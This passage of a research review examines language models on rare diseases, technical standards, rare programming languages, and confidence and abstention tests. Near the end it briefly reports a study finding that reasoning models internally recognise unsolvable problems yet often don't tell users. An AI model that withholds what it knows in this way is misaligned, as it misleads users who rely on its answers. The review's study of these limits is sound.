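Low accuracy also limits how much abstaining can help. If a model is right on a share p of cases and answers only a share c of them, the accuracy of those answers can't exceed p/c (or 100%, if p/c is greater than 1). In 1,000 ultra-rare cases, for example, Llama-3.1-8B would get about 46 right, so if it answered only 100 of them, its accuracy would be at most about 46%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets at least a tenth of the cases right, so this limit doesn't apply when it answers only a tenth of them.

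Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared sets of test cases. They defined a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in a million. Such diseases made up 53% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store, the source of Reese and colleagues' cases, and 29% of those in RareBench. Average top-1 accuracy was 22% on the Phenopacket Store and 52% on RareBench.

Rarity can't explain all of this difference. A third set of cases had almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, but language models without extra tools scored 16–20% on it, compared with 32–46% for the better ones on RareBench. The third set had one patient per disease, while RareBench has several patients for many of its diseases, so a system that recognises one well-described disease can get several RareBench cases right.

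### Adding text about the least documented diseases

The RaDaR researchers came closer to testing the effect of scarce text directly. They set aside up to three published case reports per disease for testing and used the rest for training. The training cases covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, which means hardly any of these diseases had more than three usable reports in the collection.

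To fill the gaps, the researchers had GPT-4o write up to 30 fictional cases for each disease, based on the signs listed in Orphanet. They trained one 14-billion-parameter model on real cases alone and another on both real and fictional cases. The second model was more accurate, and it had the largest advantage, 7.3 percentage points, on diseases with no real cases in the training data. The experiment is roughly the reverse of Kandpal and colleagues', in which deleting documents made a model worse on common facts. The result is good evidence that missing text causes some of the failures on rare diseases, though it doesn't show how many.

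Adding more fictional cases brought steadily smaller gains. Accuracy grew roughly in proportion to n^0.082, where n is the number of fictional cases per disease, so going from one case to 30 raised accuracy by only about a third. The fictional cases increased coverage of the rarest diseases from 3.5% to 33%, but nearly 2,000 rare diseases remained outside the training data because Orphanet had no list of their signs from which to generate useful cases.

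A specialist model may also learn little about diseases outside its training set. Nguyen and colleagues describe one such model, MINT, whose top-1 accuracy was 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on others. A model with access to a search system but without the special training scored 13.8% on the diseases MINT had not trained on.

### Other languages and incomplete records

Language has made little difference in these tests. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o the same 4,917 published cases in ten languages. Its top-1 accuracy was 19.9% in English and between 16.9% and 20.6% in the other nine, which included Czech, Turkish and Japanese. The medical model Meditron3-70B also did about as well in the other languages as in English.

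These percentages leave out cases in which GPT-4o gave no usable diagnosis, which happened once in English and 247 times in Japanese (5% of cases). Counting those as failures lowers accuracy in Japanese from 16.9% to 16.1%, which changes the comparison only slightly.

The test was favourable to the other languages. Medical experts had translated the findings, so the models didn't have to interpret a patient's own words, and the prompts asked for the diagnosis in English. Each language also makes up at least about 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. The results suggest that a model can use medical knowledge learned in English when it reads findings in Turkish, but we can't infer much from them about Amharic or Sepedi.

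The performance of smaller models may depend more on the language used. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* covers 121 diseases from China's official list of rare diseases. The two Llama 3.1 models did better in English than in Chinese, while the two Qwen2.5 models, which were developed in China, did about equally well in both.

There is much less evidence on patients from populations that medical research has neglected. The hospital records in these tests come mainly from the United States and China, with a small set from Singapore, and the main results are not broken down by ancestry. If most published descriptions of a disease concern European patients, a model might miss it in someone whose signs differ, but these tests can't show how often that happens.

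*One Score, Two Decisions* reports a disadvantage for patients with little in their medical records. The paper's matching program marks a suggestion as reliable when its first choice scores far above its second. In the sample, it did this for none of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings, but for 25% of those with more than 15. Yet its suggestions for the first group were right 19% of the time, not far below the 24% for patients with eight to 11 findings. Someone at a first appointment with a general practitioner could therefore get a correct suggestion that the program doesn't mark as reliable.

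### Doctors with and without a model

All of these tests compare models' answers with an answer key. The RaDaR researchers also ran a randomised trial, reported in June 2026, to find out whether a model helps doctors. They assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. The doctors worked in internal medicine, neurology or paediatrics, and half had no more than four years' experience. Each doctor diagnosed five real cases from a Beijing hospital, first unaided and then with the assigned help. The internet-only group was not allowed to use any language model.

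| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Accuracy unaided | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

With help, the RaDaR group was 21 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 11 to 32) and took about the same time per case. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in, and they accepted closely related diagnoses as correct. This is strong evidence that the model helped these doctors with these cases.

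The last row is more worrying. It gives the share of each group's wrong diagnoses in which the doctor reported high or very high confidence. Multiplying this share by the error rates gives about 20 confident wrong diagnoses per 100 cases in the internet group and about 33 in the RaDaR group. The model reduced total errors but increased the errors a doctor would be least likely to question. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory, and the trial didn't follow patients to see what harm such errors might do.

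The *RareLens* study measured how often a model's advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. Twenty-three doctors assessed cases before and after seeing the model's output. For diagnosis at the first visit, the advice corrected 47.4% of the doctors' errors and made 4.8% of their correct answers wrong. The study counted a diagnosis as correct if it was in the top five. Because the doctors had missed most of the rare diseases, the advice corrected far more answers than it made wrong.

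The *RareLens* study also included 916 patients without a rare disease, a group most tests omit. Unaided doctors suspected a rare disease in only 37% of the patients who had one. With the system's help they suspected one in 57%, and the system alone did so in 78%. The doctors evidently rejected some good advice, perhaps because they had already settled on an answer.

However, screening every patient would produce many false alarms. In a larger test, where 27% of patients had a rare disease, 82% of the system's alarms were correct. It detected 77.8% of the rare diseases and cleared 93.5% of the other patients. If only 5% of patients had a rare disease, which is closer to the share in the general population, about 61% of its alarms would be false at the same detection and clearance rates.

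The RaDaR researchers also checked the records of 113 patients to see whether RaDaR could have helped doctors reach a diagnosis earlier. At each visit, RaDaR listed up to ten possible diseases. In 61% of cases, the list included the final diagnosis before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. The average potential time saved was 1.9 months. But a doctor at the time would have seen the other suggestions too, and the study didn't measure the cost of investigating them.

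### Failure or improvement

Models fail on many rare diseases, but they can still help doctors diagnose them. The doctors in the trial got about one case in eight right unaided, so a model that was wrong half the time could still be useful to them. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most clinicians see only a few such cases in their careers. The same model might add very little for a geneticist with genome data and Exomiser.

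The benefit may not extend to the least documented diseases. The trial's results are broken down by doctors' experience and specialty but not by disease rarity, and every case came from a leading hospital that had diagnosed it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 22% on ultra-rare diseases, higher than the 12% the doctors scored unaided, but the cases were different. If doctors also score about 12% on ultra-rare diseases, even that model could help them, as long as they don't become as confident in its wrong suggestions as the doctors in the trial did.

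## Tests on technical standards and little-used programming languages

A technical standard sets out how to design, build or test something, such as an electrical installation or a mobile network. Most standards are voluntary, but some carry legal weight. In Europe, as *Standards and Safety* (2026) explains, equipment that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the safety requirements of the relevant directive. An engineer who relies on a model's answer therefore needs the exact requirement, not just a good general account of the subject.

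### Why standards are hard to learn

A model may have only summaries, course slides and forum posts from which to learn about a paywalled standard. These sources tend to explain the standard's purpose but omit its tables, which contain most of the values an engineer needs.

Standards also vary by country. European structural standards share a common text, but each country sets some values in a national annex. The 2004 edition of Eurocode 2, for concrete structures, recommends 1.0 for one coefficient in the formula for design strength, while the British annex sets it at 0.85 for bending and axial loads. An engineer in Britain who used the recommended value for those loads would overestimate the concrete's design strength by about 18%.

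Building codes differ in the same way. In Hong Kong, the *Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011* requires exit doors that serve more than 30 people to open in the direction of escape. The International Building Code, the basis of most American building codes, sets the threshold at 50 people, and official guidance for England makes this a firm requirement only above 60. An exit door that opens inwards could therefore be allowed for a 40-person room in Chicago but not in Hong Kong.

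Models make similar errors when a standard has more than one edition. South Korea split its fire safety code into separate performance and technical codes in 2022. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that search engines often rank pages about the old code highest because they have accumulated more clicks, and that models such as GPT-4o often cite the old code, but it gives no rate for this error. Mobile network specifications come in numbered releases, and the 2,445 specifications used for training in *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025) run from Release 8 to Release 19. Products of the same kind can also have different limits. *ElecSafety* (2026), a test on microcontroller boards, uses the fact that the same action can be safe on one board and hazardous on another.

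### Fire safety codes

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code with 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions. GPT-5 drafted many of the questions, and two local architects and a fire engineer checked them. When the prompt named Hong Kong, multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 66% for DeepSeek-7B to 90% for Grok-4, which may have benefited from searching the web. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86%.

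These scores probably overstate how well the models know the Hong Kong code. Removing Hong Kong from the prompt lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that general knowledge of fire safety was enough for many questions. One published question is whether an escape route may pass through a locked storeroom containing solvents. Another, open-ended question is about an inward-opening door in a restaurant with 80 customers. That number is above the Hong Kong, American and English thresholds, so a model that applied the wrong country's rule would still reject the door, and a restaurant with 40 customers would have been a better test.

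The open questions were harder. Local professionals rated answers from five model versions without knowing which had written them, and average accuracy scores ranged from 57% for Qwen2.5-7B to 66% for Claude Opus 4.5. Under the marking scheme, an answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause scored 80% and one with fabricated content scored 30%, so the averages are not percentages of correct answers. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had major problems. The raters scored every model higher for clarity than for accuracy, so clear writing was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

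The ratings are also less certain than they look. The researchers dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed sharply about the answers, and agreement on the rest was only moderate. They note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret a provision in different ways.

Chae and colleagues compared five models' answers to 3,395 multiple-choice questions on Korean fire safety law, with and without the relevant text. Each question required two linked documents. For example, one decree defines a "windowless floor" by comparing the area of its openings with the floor area, but another decree explains how to measure floor area. The models got 56–67% of the questions right without any documents and 79–86% with both.

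In another test, the models received only the first document and had the option of replying that the question couldn't be answered, which was always the correct reply. GPT-4o chose it for 72% of questions, and the four smaller models chose it for 43–54%. Standards often refer to each other, so a system that finds the obvious document but misses the one it refers to could easily give a confident wrong answer.

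### Mobile network specifications

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks and publishes them for free. *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026) describes a collection of more than 30,000 3GPP documents with about 535 million words. Tests on these specifications can show whether free publication is enough for models to learn a standard.

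A good score on general telecommunications knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model knows the specifications well. On TeleQnA, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2023, models did worst on the questions about standards. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, later reported that GPT-4 scored 75% on TeleQnA and 39% on a separate test using 3GPP documents. In January 2026, the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* showed Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b both scoring about 78% on TeleQnA, but 51% and 25% respectively on the 3GPP test.

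However, the 3GPP test is an odd measure of that knowledge. It consists of excerpts labelled with the working group responsible for them, as Powell explains in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*. A model could know what a specification requires without knowing which working group wrote it.

In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) tested models directly on the contents of tables in 13 specifications. They wrote 500 multiple-choice questions and had eight experts check them. Each model answered every question 16 times, and its most common answer counted.

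| Model | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 91.8% |

The prompt named the table and the document, which gave the models enough information to identify the right specification. The larger models could read the tables well when given them but couldn't recall their contents. The test included only open-weight models, and the strongest commercial models may recall more.

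Lack of exposure seems to be a large part of the cause. When Ezzakri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3GPP material, its score without the table rose from 26% to 58%, well above GPT-OSS-120B's. The material included some of the tables used in the test but none of the questions. The developers of the original models could have downloaded these tables too, but availability online did not make the models familiar with them, as with the medical codes that models failed to recall.

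Real search systems don't always find the right table. *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* reports that retrieval raised accuracy from 45% to 71% on another set of 3GPP questions. Applying the rules is even harder, and Powell reports that the best models scored under 30 on a test of turning an engineer's request into a valid network configuration. Specialist models have since improved on GSMA's tests. In June, Khalifa University (2026) reported that its TelecomGPT-R1 averaged 89.6% across the leaderboard, the highest score at the time.

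### Electrical and industrial standards

There is much less evidence on other standards. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a small experiment with 30 queries about the National Electrical Code, the main American code for wiring. One AI agent searched the code, and others, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its answer in turn. After two or three rewrites, the answers began to lose essential content. The experiment shows that a system can find the right clause and then make its answer worse by rewriting it. It did not test what the model knew without access to the code.

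The largest test in this area is poorly suited to measuring reliability on thinly documented subjects. For *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled 43,282 questions on seven industries, including aerospace, rail and electric power. Their sources were all public and included textbooks and research papers as well as standards. Because they wanted to test general industrial knowledge, they removed 745 questions that could be answered only with the source document in hand. These could easily include questions about a single limit in one table of a standard.

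No published test appears to measure how accurately models answer questions about paywalled standards, national annexes, or functional safety standards, which govern the electronics that shut down a dangerous machine. The tests above mostly use documents that are free online, probably because researchers can share them. Models may well do worse on standards that publishers sell.

A good test would cover the same requirement in several countries' codes and several editions, using cases where the values differ. It would need licensed copies of paywalled standards, and free standards of similar difficulty for comparison. Models would answer with and without the text of the standard, and engineers would mark the value, clause number and edition separately. It would be most useful to record whether a wrong answer is the correct value for another country or an earlier edition, because that would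 distinguish mixing up standards from guessing. Some questions should leave out the country, to see whether the model asks for it.

### Common and rare programming languages

Programming languages come closer to this ideal. Researchers can set the same task in a common language and a rare one, run the code to see whether it works, and use the number of public projects in each language to estimate how much of it was in the training text.

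Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, compared nine programming languages on two sets of tasks from MultiPL-E, which translates standard programming tasks into many languages, and on 227 harder tasks. They measured pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's first attempt passes every test. The table shows results for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed, and its easier tasks are one of the two MultiPL-E sets.

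| Language | Public GitHub projects | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 97% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 93% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 74% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 84% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 87% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 84% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 80% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 5% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 7% | 1% |

Across the four models and all the tasks, pass@1 averaged 79% for Python and Java, 62% for the next five languages, and 9% for Gleam and MoonBit. Accuracy did not fall steadily with popularity. On the harder tasks, o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell as in Java, which has about 120 times as many projects, but failed almost completely in Gleam. One reason is that Gleam's first stable version came out in March 2024, after OpenAI had finished collecting o3-mini's training data. For that model, the last two rows show performance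 with almost no training text, rather than a little.

The kinds of error support this. In the better-documented languages, apart from Java, typically fewer than 10% of failures came from breaking the language's grammar, but in Gleam and MoonBit most did, including about two-thirds of GPT-4o's. The models usually succeeded only when a task was trivial and the answer looked the same in a familiar language. For example, the MoonBit code to compute the volume of a cube is nearly identical to Java. A model can get such a task right by relying on the familiar language, just as it can answer a question about Jersey law correctly by applying an English rule that happens to be the same.

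Newer models have had similar trouble. Li and Krishnamachari (2026) found in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* that GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 exercises (90%) in Python but only 22 of 56 (39%) in Idris, an obscure language. The exercises differed between the two languages, so the comparison is approximate. Giving the model manuals and reference guides raised its Idris score to only about 60%, according to ITPro.

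### Letting models run their code

Like programmers, models can correct mistakes in a first attempt by using a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run and reports errors. In *Generative Compilation* (2026), a test of recent models, the average share of programs that failed to compile fell from 65.9% to 20.7% when the models received the compiler's messages and tried again, and to 13.1% when the messages arrived while the model was still writing. Correctness also improved, although a program that compiles can still give the wrong result.

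Two studies of esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange, show that a model's success depends heavily on how it uses feedback. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), Sharma and Chopra gave five models the same 80 problems in ordinary and esoteric languages. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than 11% in any esoteric language, even with the documentation, solved examples or up to five rounds of error messages.

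A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of these languages. The models worked as agents that could save files, reuse earlier work and run code any number of times. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, up from an average of about 5% on these languages with five rounds of feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

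The two strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language themselves. For Brainfuck, which has only eight single-character commands, they wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6. Describing the strategy to Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not help, but giving it a library of working Python tools raised its score from 12 to 64. Haiku solved only seven problems even with the library, and allowing it more test runs made little difference.

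The amount of text available about a language poorly predicted these agents' results. Every agent did better in Whitespace, which has 125 tagged GitHub projects, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. Once an agent can test its own work, the difficulty of the language seems to matter more than how much the training data covered it. But these problems are short and artificial, and a company's private language may have large libraries that an agent can't work out by experiment.

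For most questions about standards, there is no equivalent of a compiler to catch errors. If a model gives an architect the American threshold for a Hong Kong exit door, no error appears until someone checks the drawings against the local code. For network configurations, software can confirm that a file has the required structure, but not that every value is right for the network.

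## Tests of whether models recognise what they do not know

When no software can catch a wrong answer about a building code, the user has to rely on signs of doubt from the model. Test results on these signs can seem to conflict, partly because researchers have asked three different questions: whether the model's confidence is lower on rare subjects, whether it is low enough to match the fall in accuracy, and whether the model declines to answer.

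Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about English tenancy law correctly but only 50% of those about Jersey's, while its average confidence falls from 90% to 80%. It is then overconfident by 30 points on Jersey law. If it abstains only when its confidence is below 60%, it may still answer nearly every Jersey question. The same model would therefore do well in a study that checked only whether confidence fell, but badly in one that counted abstentions.

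### Whether confidence falls

*TailNLG* (2026), a test of turning database facts into sentences, found that models had higher perplexity for less documented Wikidata entities than for the best-documented ones. Higher perplexity means that a model gives lower probability to the words in a text. Unfamiliar names alone can raise it, so this result doesn't show that a model would be less confident in a false answer about an obscure person.

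Users don't normally see these probabilities. They can ask the model to state its confidence, but the figure it gives is often unreliable. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that, on scientific questions, models trained to follow instructions mostly stated one of a few high figures, which did not correlate with whether their answers were right.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several measures of confidence on PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects. The calibration error of stated confidence averaged 0.59 for instruction-trained models and 0.71 for reasoning models. To show how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones, the paper also reports the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; random guessing would give 0.5. For the instruction-trained models,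 stated confidence scored 0.65 and the probability the model gave to the words of its answer scored 0.83.

The probability of the words was usually lower for wrong answers, but its calibration error was still 0.41, so it was far from the right level. A developer with enough marked answers could correct the level. A third measure, which uses the model's attention to different words, had a calibration error of only 0.05 but scored just 0.61 at separating right answers from wrong ones. A measure can get such a result by giving almost every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy, which does little to help someone judge a single answer.

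These averages cover all of PopQA, so they don't show whether errors grow as subjects become less popular. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) groups its results by the popularity of the answer the model chose in a multiple-choice test, not the popularity of the subject. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, but accuracy was 45% when the model chose an obscure name and 3% when it chose a famous one. Random guessing would do better than 3%, so the famous names must mostly have been wrong answers that the researchers added as decoys.

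The result therefore does not measure accuracy on famous subjects, but it shows that a model's confidence did not indicate when it had picked a familiar wrong answer. When the right choice was "None of the Above", models picked it only 11% of the time and picked the most popular name 34% of the time. A model that gives the English penalty for an unprotected Jersey deposit makes the same kind of mistake, and repeated sampling can also fail to detect it.

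### Confidence in rare programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) is the broadest test of whether models' confidence falls far enough when they know less. The Dunning–Kruger effect, reported by psychologists, is the tendency of people who do worst at a task to overestimate themselves most. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Most languages had 1,000 questions, but Ceylon, which had the fewest, had only 90.

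The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, each model stated a figure between 0 and 1 with its answer. For relative confidence, each model was given two questions and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers used many such choices to calculate a confidence score for each question, much as chess federations calculate players' ratings from game results.

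By both measures, models were more overconfident in languages they handled badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, their confidence was closer to their accuracy or below it. Weaker models were also more overconfident overall than stronger ones.

This pattern is less informative than it looks, because it appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose confidence follows accuracy along a straight line:

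confidence = a + b × accuracy

If a model's confidence is a + b × accuracy, its overconfidence is a − (1 − b) × accuracy, which rises as accuracy falls for any b below 1. Suppose a model gets 90% of Python questions and 50% of Ceylon questions right. If its confidence is 85% for both (b = 0), its overconfidence goes from −5 to +35 points. If its confidence falls from 85% to 65% (b = 0.5), its overconfidence goes from −5 to +15 points. Both cases show the Dunning–Kruger pattern, but in the second the drop in confidence warns the user about Ceylon. The paper doesn't report b, which would be more useful than knowing that the pattern is present.

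Chance also adds to the pattern, because a model that happens to do badly on the 90 questions will have lower measured accuracy and, by the same amount, higher measured overconfidence. At an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that psychologists have long debated whether the human effect is a statistical artefact of this sort.

The relative scores are even harder to compare with accuracy, because the researchers rescaled them so that the lowest-rated question got 0 and the highest-rated got 1. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean an estimated 60% chance that the answer is right, and a model that answered every question correctly would still have a relative score of 0 for its lowest-rated question.

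Several of the paper's tables correlate accuracy with the difference between absolute and relative confidence, which doesn't measure overconfidence. The correlation across languages is +0.775, meaning that the difference was larger where models did well. This isn't evidence that they were more overconfident where they did badly. The paper's conclusion that specialised training strengthens the effect rests on the same comparison. One table gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models. The p-value for the rank correlation, about 0.00000002, is plausible for 37 languages, but the lowest possible value for six models is about 0.003, so the figures for the models are probably a copying error.

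The evidence on rarity itself is ambiguous. Correlations with three popularity rankings of programming languages range from 0.68 to 0.80. In the text, they are presented as showing more overconfidence in rarer languages, but in the table they are labelled as correlations with confidence alone. The safest conclusion is that these models' confidence did not fall enough in the languages they knew least well. The study doesn't show whether it fell at all.

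### When the right answer is missing

A model can report low confidence in an answer without abstaining. In *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and stated their confidence. The researchers then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The last column of the table gives the share of all questions on which the model then chose a wrong answer with high confidence (the threshold was 80%).

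| Model | Confidence, right answer present | Confidence, right answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 87.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 99.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.8% | 97.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o and gave more wrong answers, but only about 23% of its wrong answers came with high confidence, compared with about 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 would therefore be safer in hospital software that hid every answer below the confidence threshold, while GPT-4o would be safer for a patient who saw the answers without confidence ratings.

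Llama's stated confidence rose to near certainty when the correct answer was not among the options. Yet the output probability of its chosen option averaged only 28%, barely above the 25% that an even split between four options would give.

The abstention rates may make the models look worse than they are. Removing the right answer doesn't remove any information about the patient, so "insufficient information" describes the problem slightly oddly, and "none of these" would have been a fairer option. A model that knew the right answer might reasonably have looked for the nearest substitute instead of abstaining.

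In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the right answers and added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, which they count as a failure. But the details were the same, and accuracy hardly changed either, so there was little reason for confidence to fall. Neither test varied how rare the diseases were.

### Invented terms

To judge whether a model should have abstained, a researcher normally has to find out what the model knows. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, avoided this problem by asking about things that don't exist. They made up terms by mixing words and parts of words from real medical, scientific and legal terms, and made up names by recombining those of real events, places and creative works. Examples include "contempt bonis", "reversion nullius" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike". They discarded any that appeared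 in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names.

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, some on only parts of the set, and asked each whether a term existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model didn't abstain. They counted a response as abstaining if the model expressed doubt or only guessed at the meaning from the parts of the term. When they asked Gemini 3.6 Flash whether an invented term existed, it treated the term as real in 6% of cases. When they asked what the term meant, it did so in 42%. For invented names, the figures were 9% and 31%.

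The table gives hallucination rates for invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
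| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Every model in the table did worse when asked what the term meant in a question that assumed it was real. Ordinary users often ask such questions. For example, a tenant who has misheard the name of a regulation will probably ask what it requires without first asking whether it exists.

Some of the answers about meaning may be more reasonable than the rates suggest. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" contains the name of a real drug, so a model that explains it as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has interpreted it much as a doctor might. Dates and places are a cleaner test because a model cannot work them out from the words in the term. Gemini 3.6 Flash still supplied a place for 27% of the invented terms.

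A web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample of the terms were real, but removing those didn't change the findings.

Low hallucination rates can also come from excessive caution. The models that abstained most on invented terms, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Responses counted as abstentions can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 and found false information in 11. In one, a model correctly doubted that a "Delta Air train crash" had happened, then described a different incident that appears to be fictitious.

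### From invented terms to rare ones

Invented terms are useful for studying thinly documented subjects only if models treat rare real terms in a similar way. To test this, Jung and Gonen collected rare real terms and names, which appeared no more than 15 times in the document collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They tested eight models on the four kinds of question, treating terms and names separately, which gave 64 combinations. Across these, the abstention rate on invented terms and names correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare ones and at 0.31 with the rate on common ones.

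The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by saying they didn't recognise the phrase. On common concepts, they more often accepted that the thing existed but didn't give the date or place.

This is good evidence that a model's behaviour on invented terms helps predict how often it will abstain on rare ones. It doesn't show that the model abstains on the right rare terms. Abstaining is always correct for an invented term, but a model may have learned a good deal about a real term that appears ten times. If it treats the two alike, it may withhold correct answers. Asking the model first whether a regulation exists is therefore an easy precaution, but a "no" doesn't prove that the regulation is fictitious.

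The comparison also left out law because none of the legal terms in the source list was rare enough to qualify. The correlation is therefore based on medical and scientific terms and on names. The closest legal evidence is Alrajeh's small test, in which models recognised that an article didn't exist much more often for the GDPR than for the Saudi law. Asking models about invented provisions in well-documented and thinly documented laws is a promising way to extend that test.

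### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Larger models know more rare facts, but they don't reliably abstain better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of invented meanings fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on every question except whether the term existed, but they are different versions, so their training may also have differed.

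Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about model size in *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out necessary details or depended on outdated information. They also found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on.

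Most of these questions have no good answer for anyone, whereas a question about an obscure statute has an answer that the model may not know. A model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions overlaps with its ability to recognise gaps in its knowledge in some cases, such as when a tenant asks a legal question without naming the jurisdiction. But a model could learn to spot missing details without getting any better at judging its own knowledge.

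Jung and Gonen also report more hallucination in reasoning models, except on direct questions about existence. But they compared different models rather than the same model before and after training for reasoning. Within GPT-OSS 20B, more reasoning was associated with less hallucination. However, at the medium setting the model often reached its text limit before answering, and the rates cover only complete responses. It is therefore possible that training for reasoning discourages abstention while extra reasoning at the time of the question does no harm.

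A model may also fail to abstain even when it has the information it needs to do so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often don't tell the user when a problem can't be solved.

Specialised training had mixed effects on invented terms from the model's own field. The medical model MedGemma 4B hallucinated in 47% of responses, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. But the medical model BioMistral hallucinated more often than its general version (76% compared with 67%), as did the legal model SaulLM (90% compared with 64%). The SaulLM result shows that extra legal text doesn't by itself teach a model to admit ignorance, so a law firm can't assume that a specialised model will do so more often. These are small models, though, and the newest legal products are much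 stronger.

### Scores that reward abstention

The tests so far mostly show how models behave when they have not been told they may abstain. An exception is AA-Omniscience, which instructs models not to guess and deducts a point for each wrong answer, so abstaining scores better on average whenever a model is less than 50% sure.

Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources, then check them for ambiguity and remove those too easy for current models. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or the name of a case. Even when instructed not to guess, all but one of the models in the original test attempted at least 65% of the questions.

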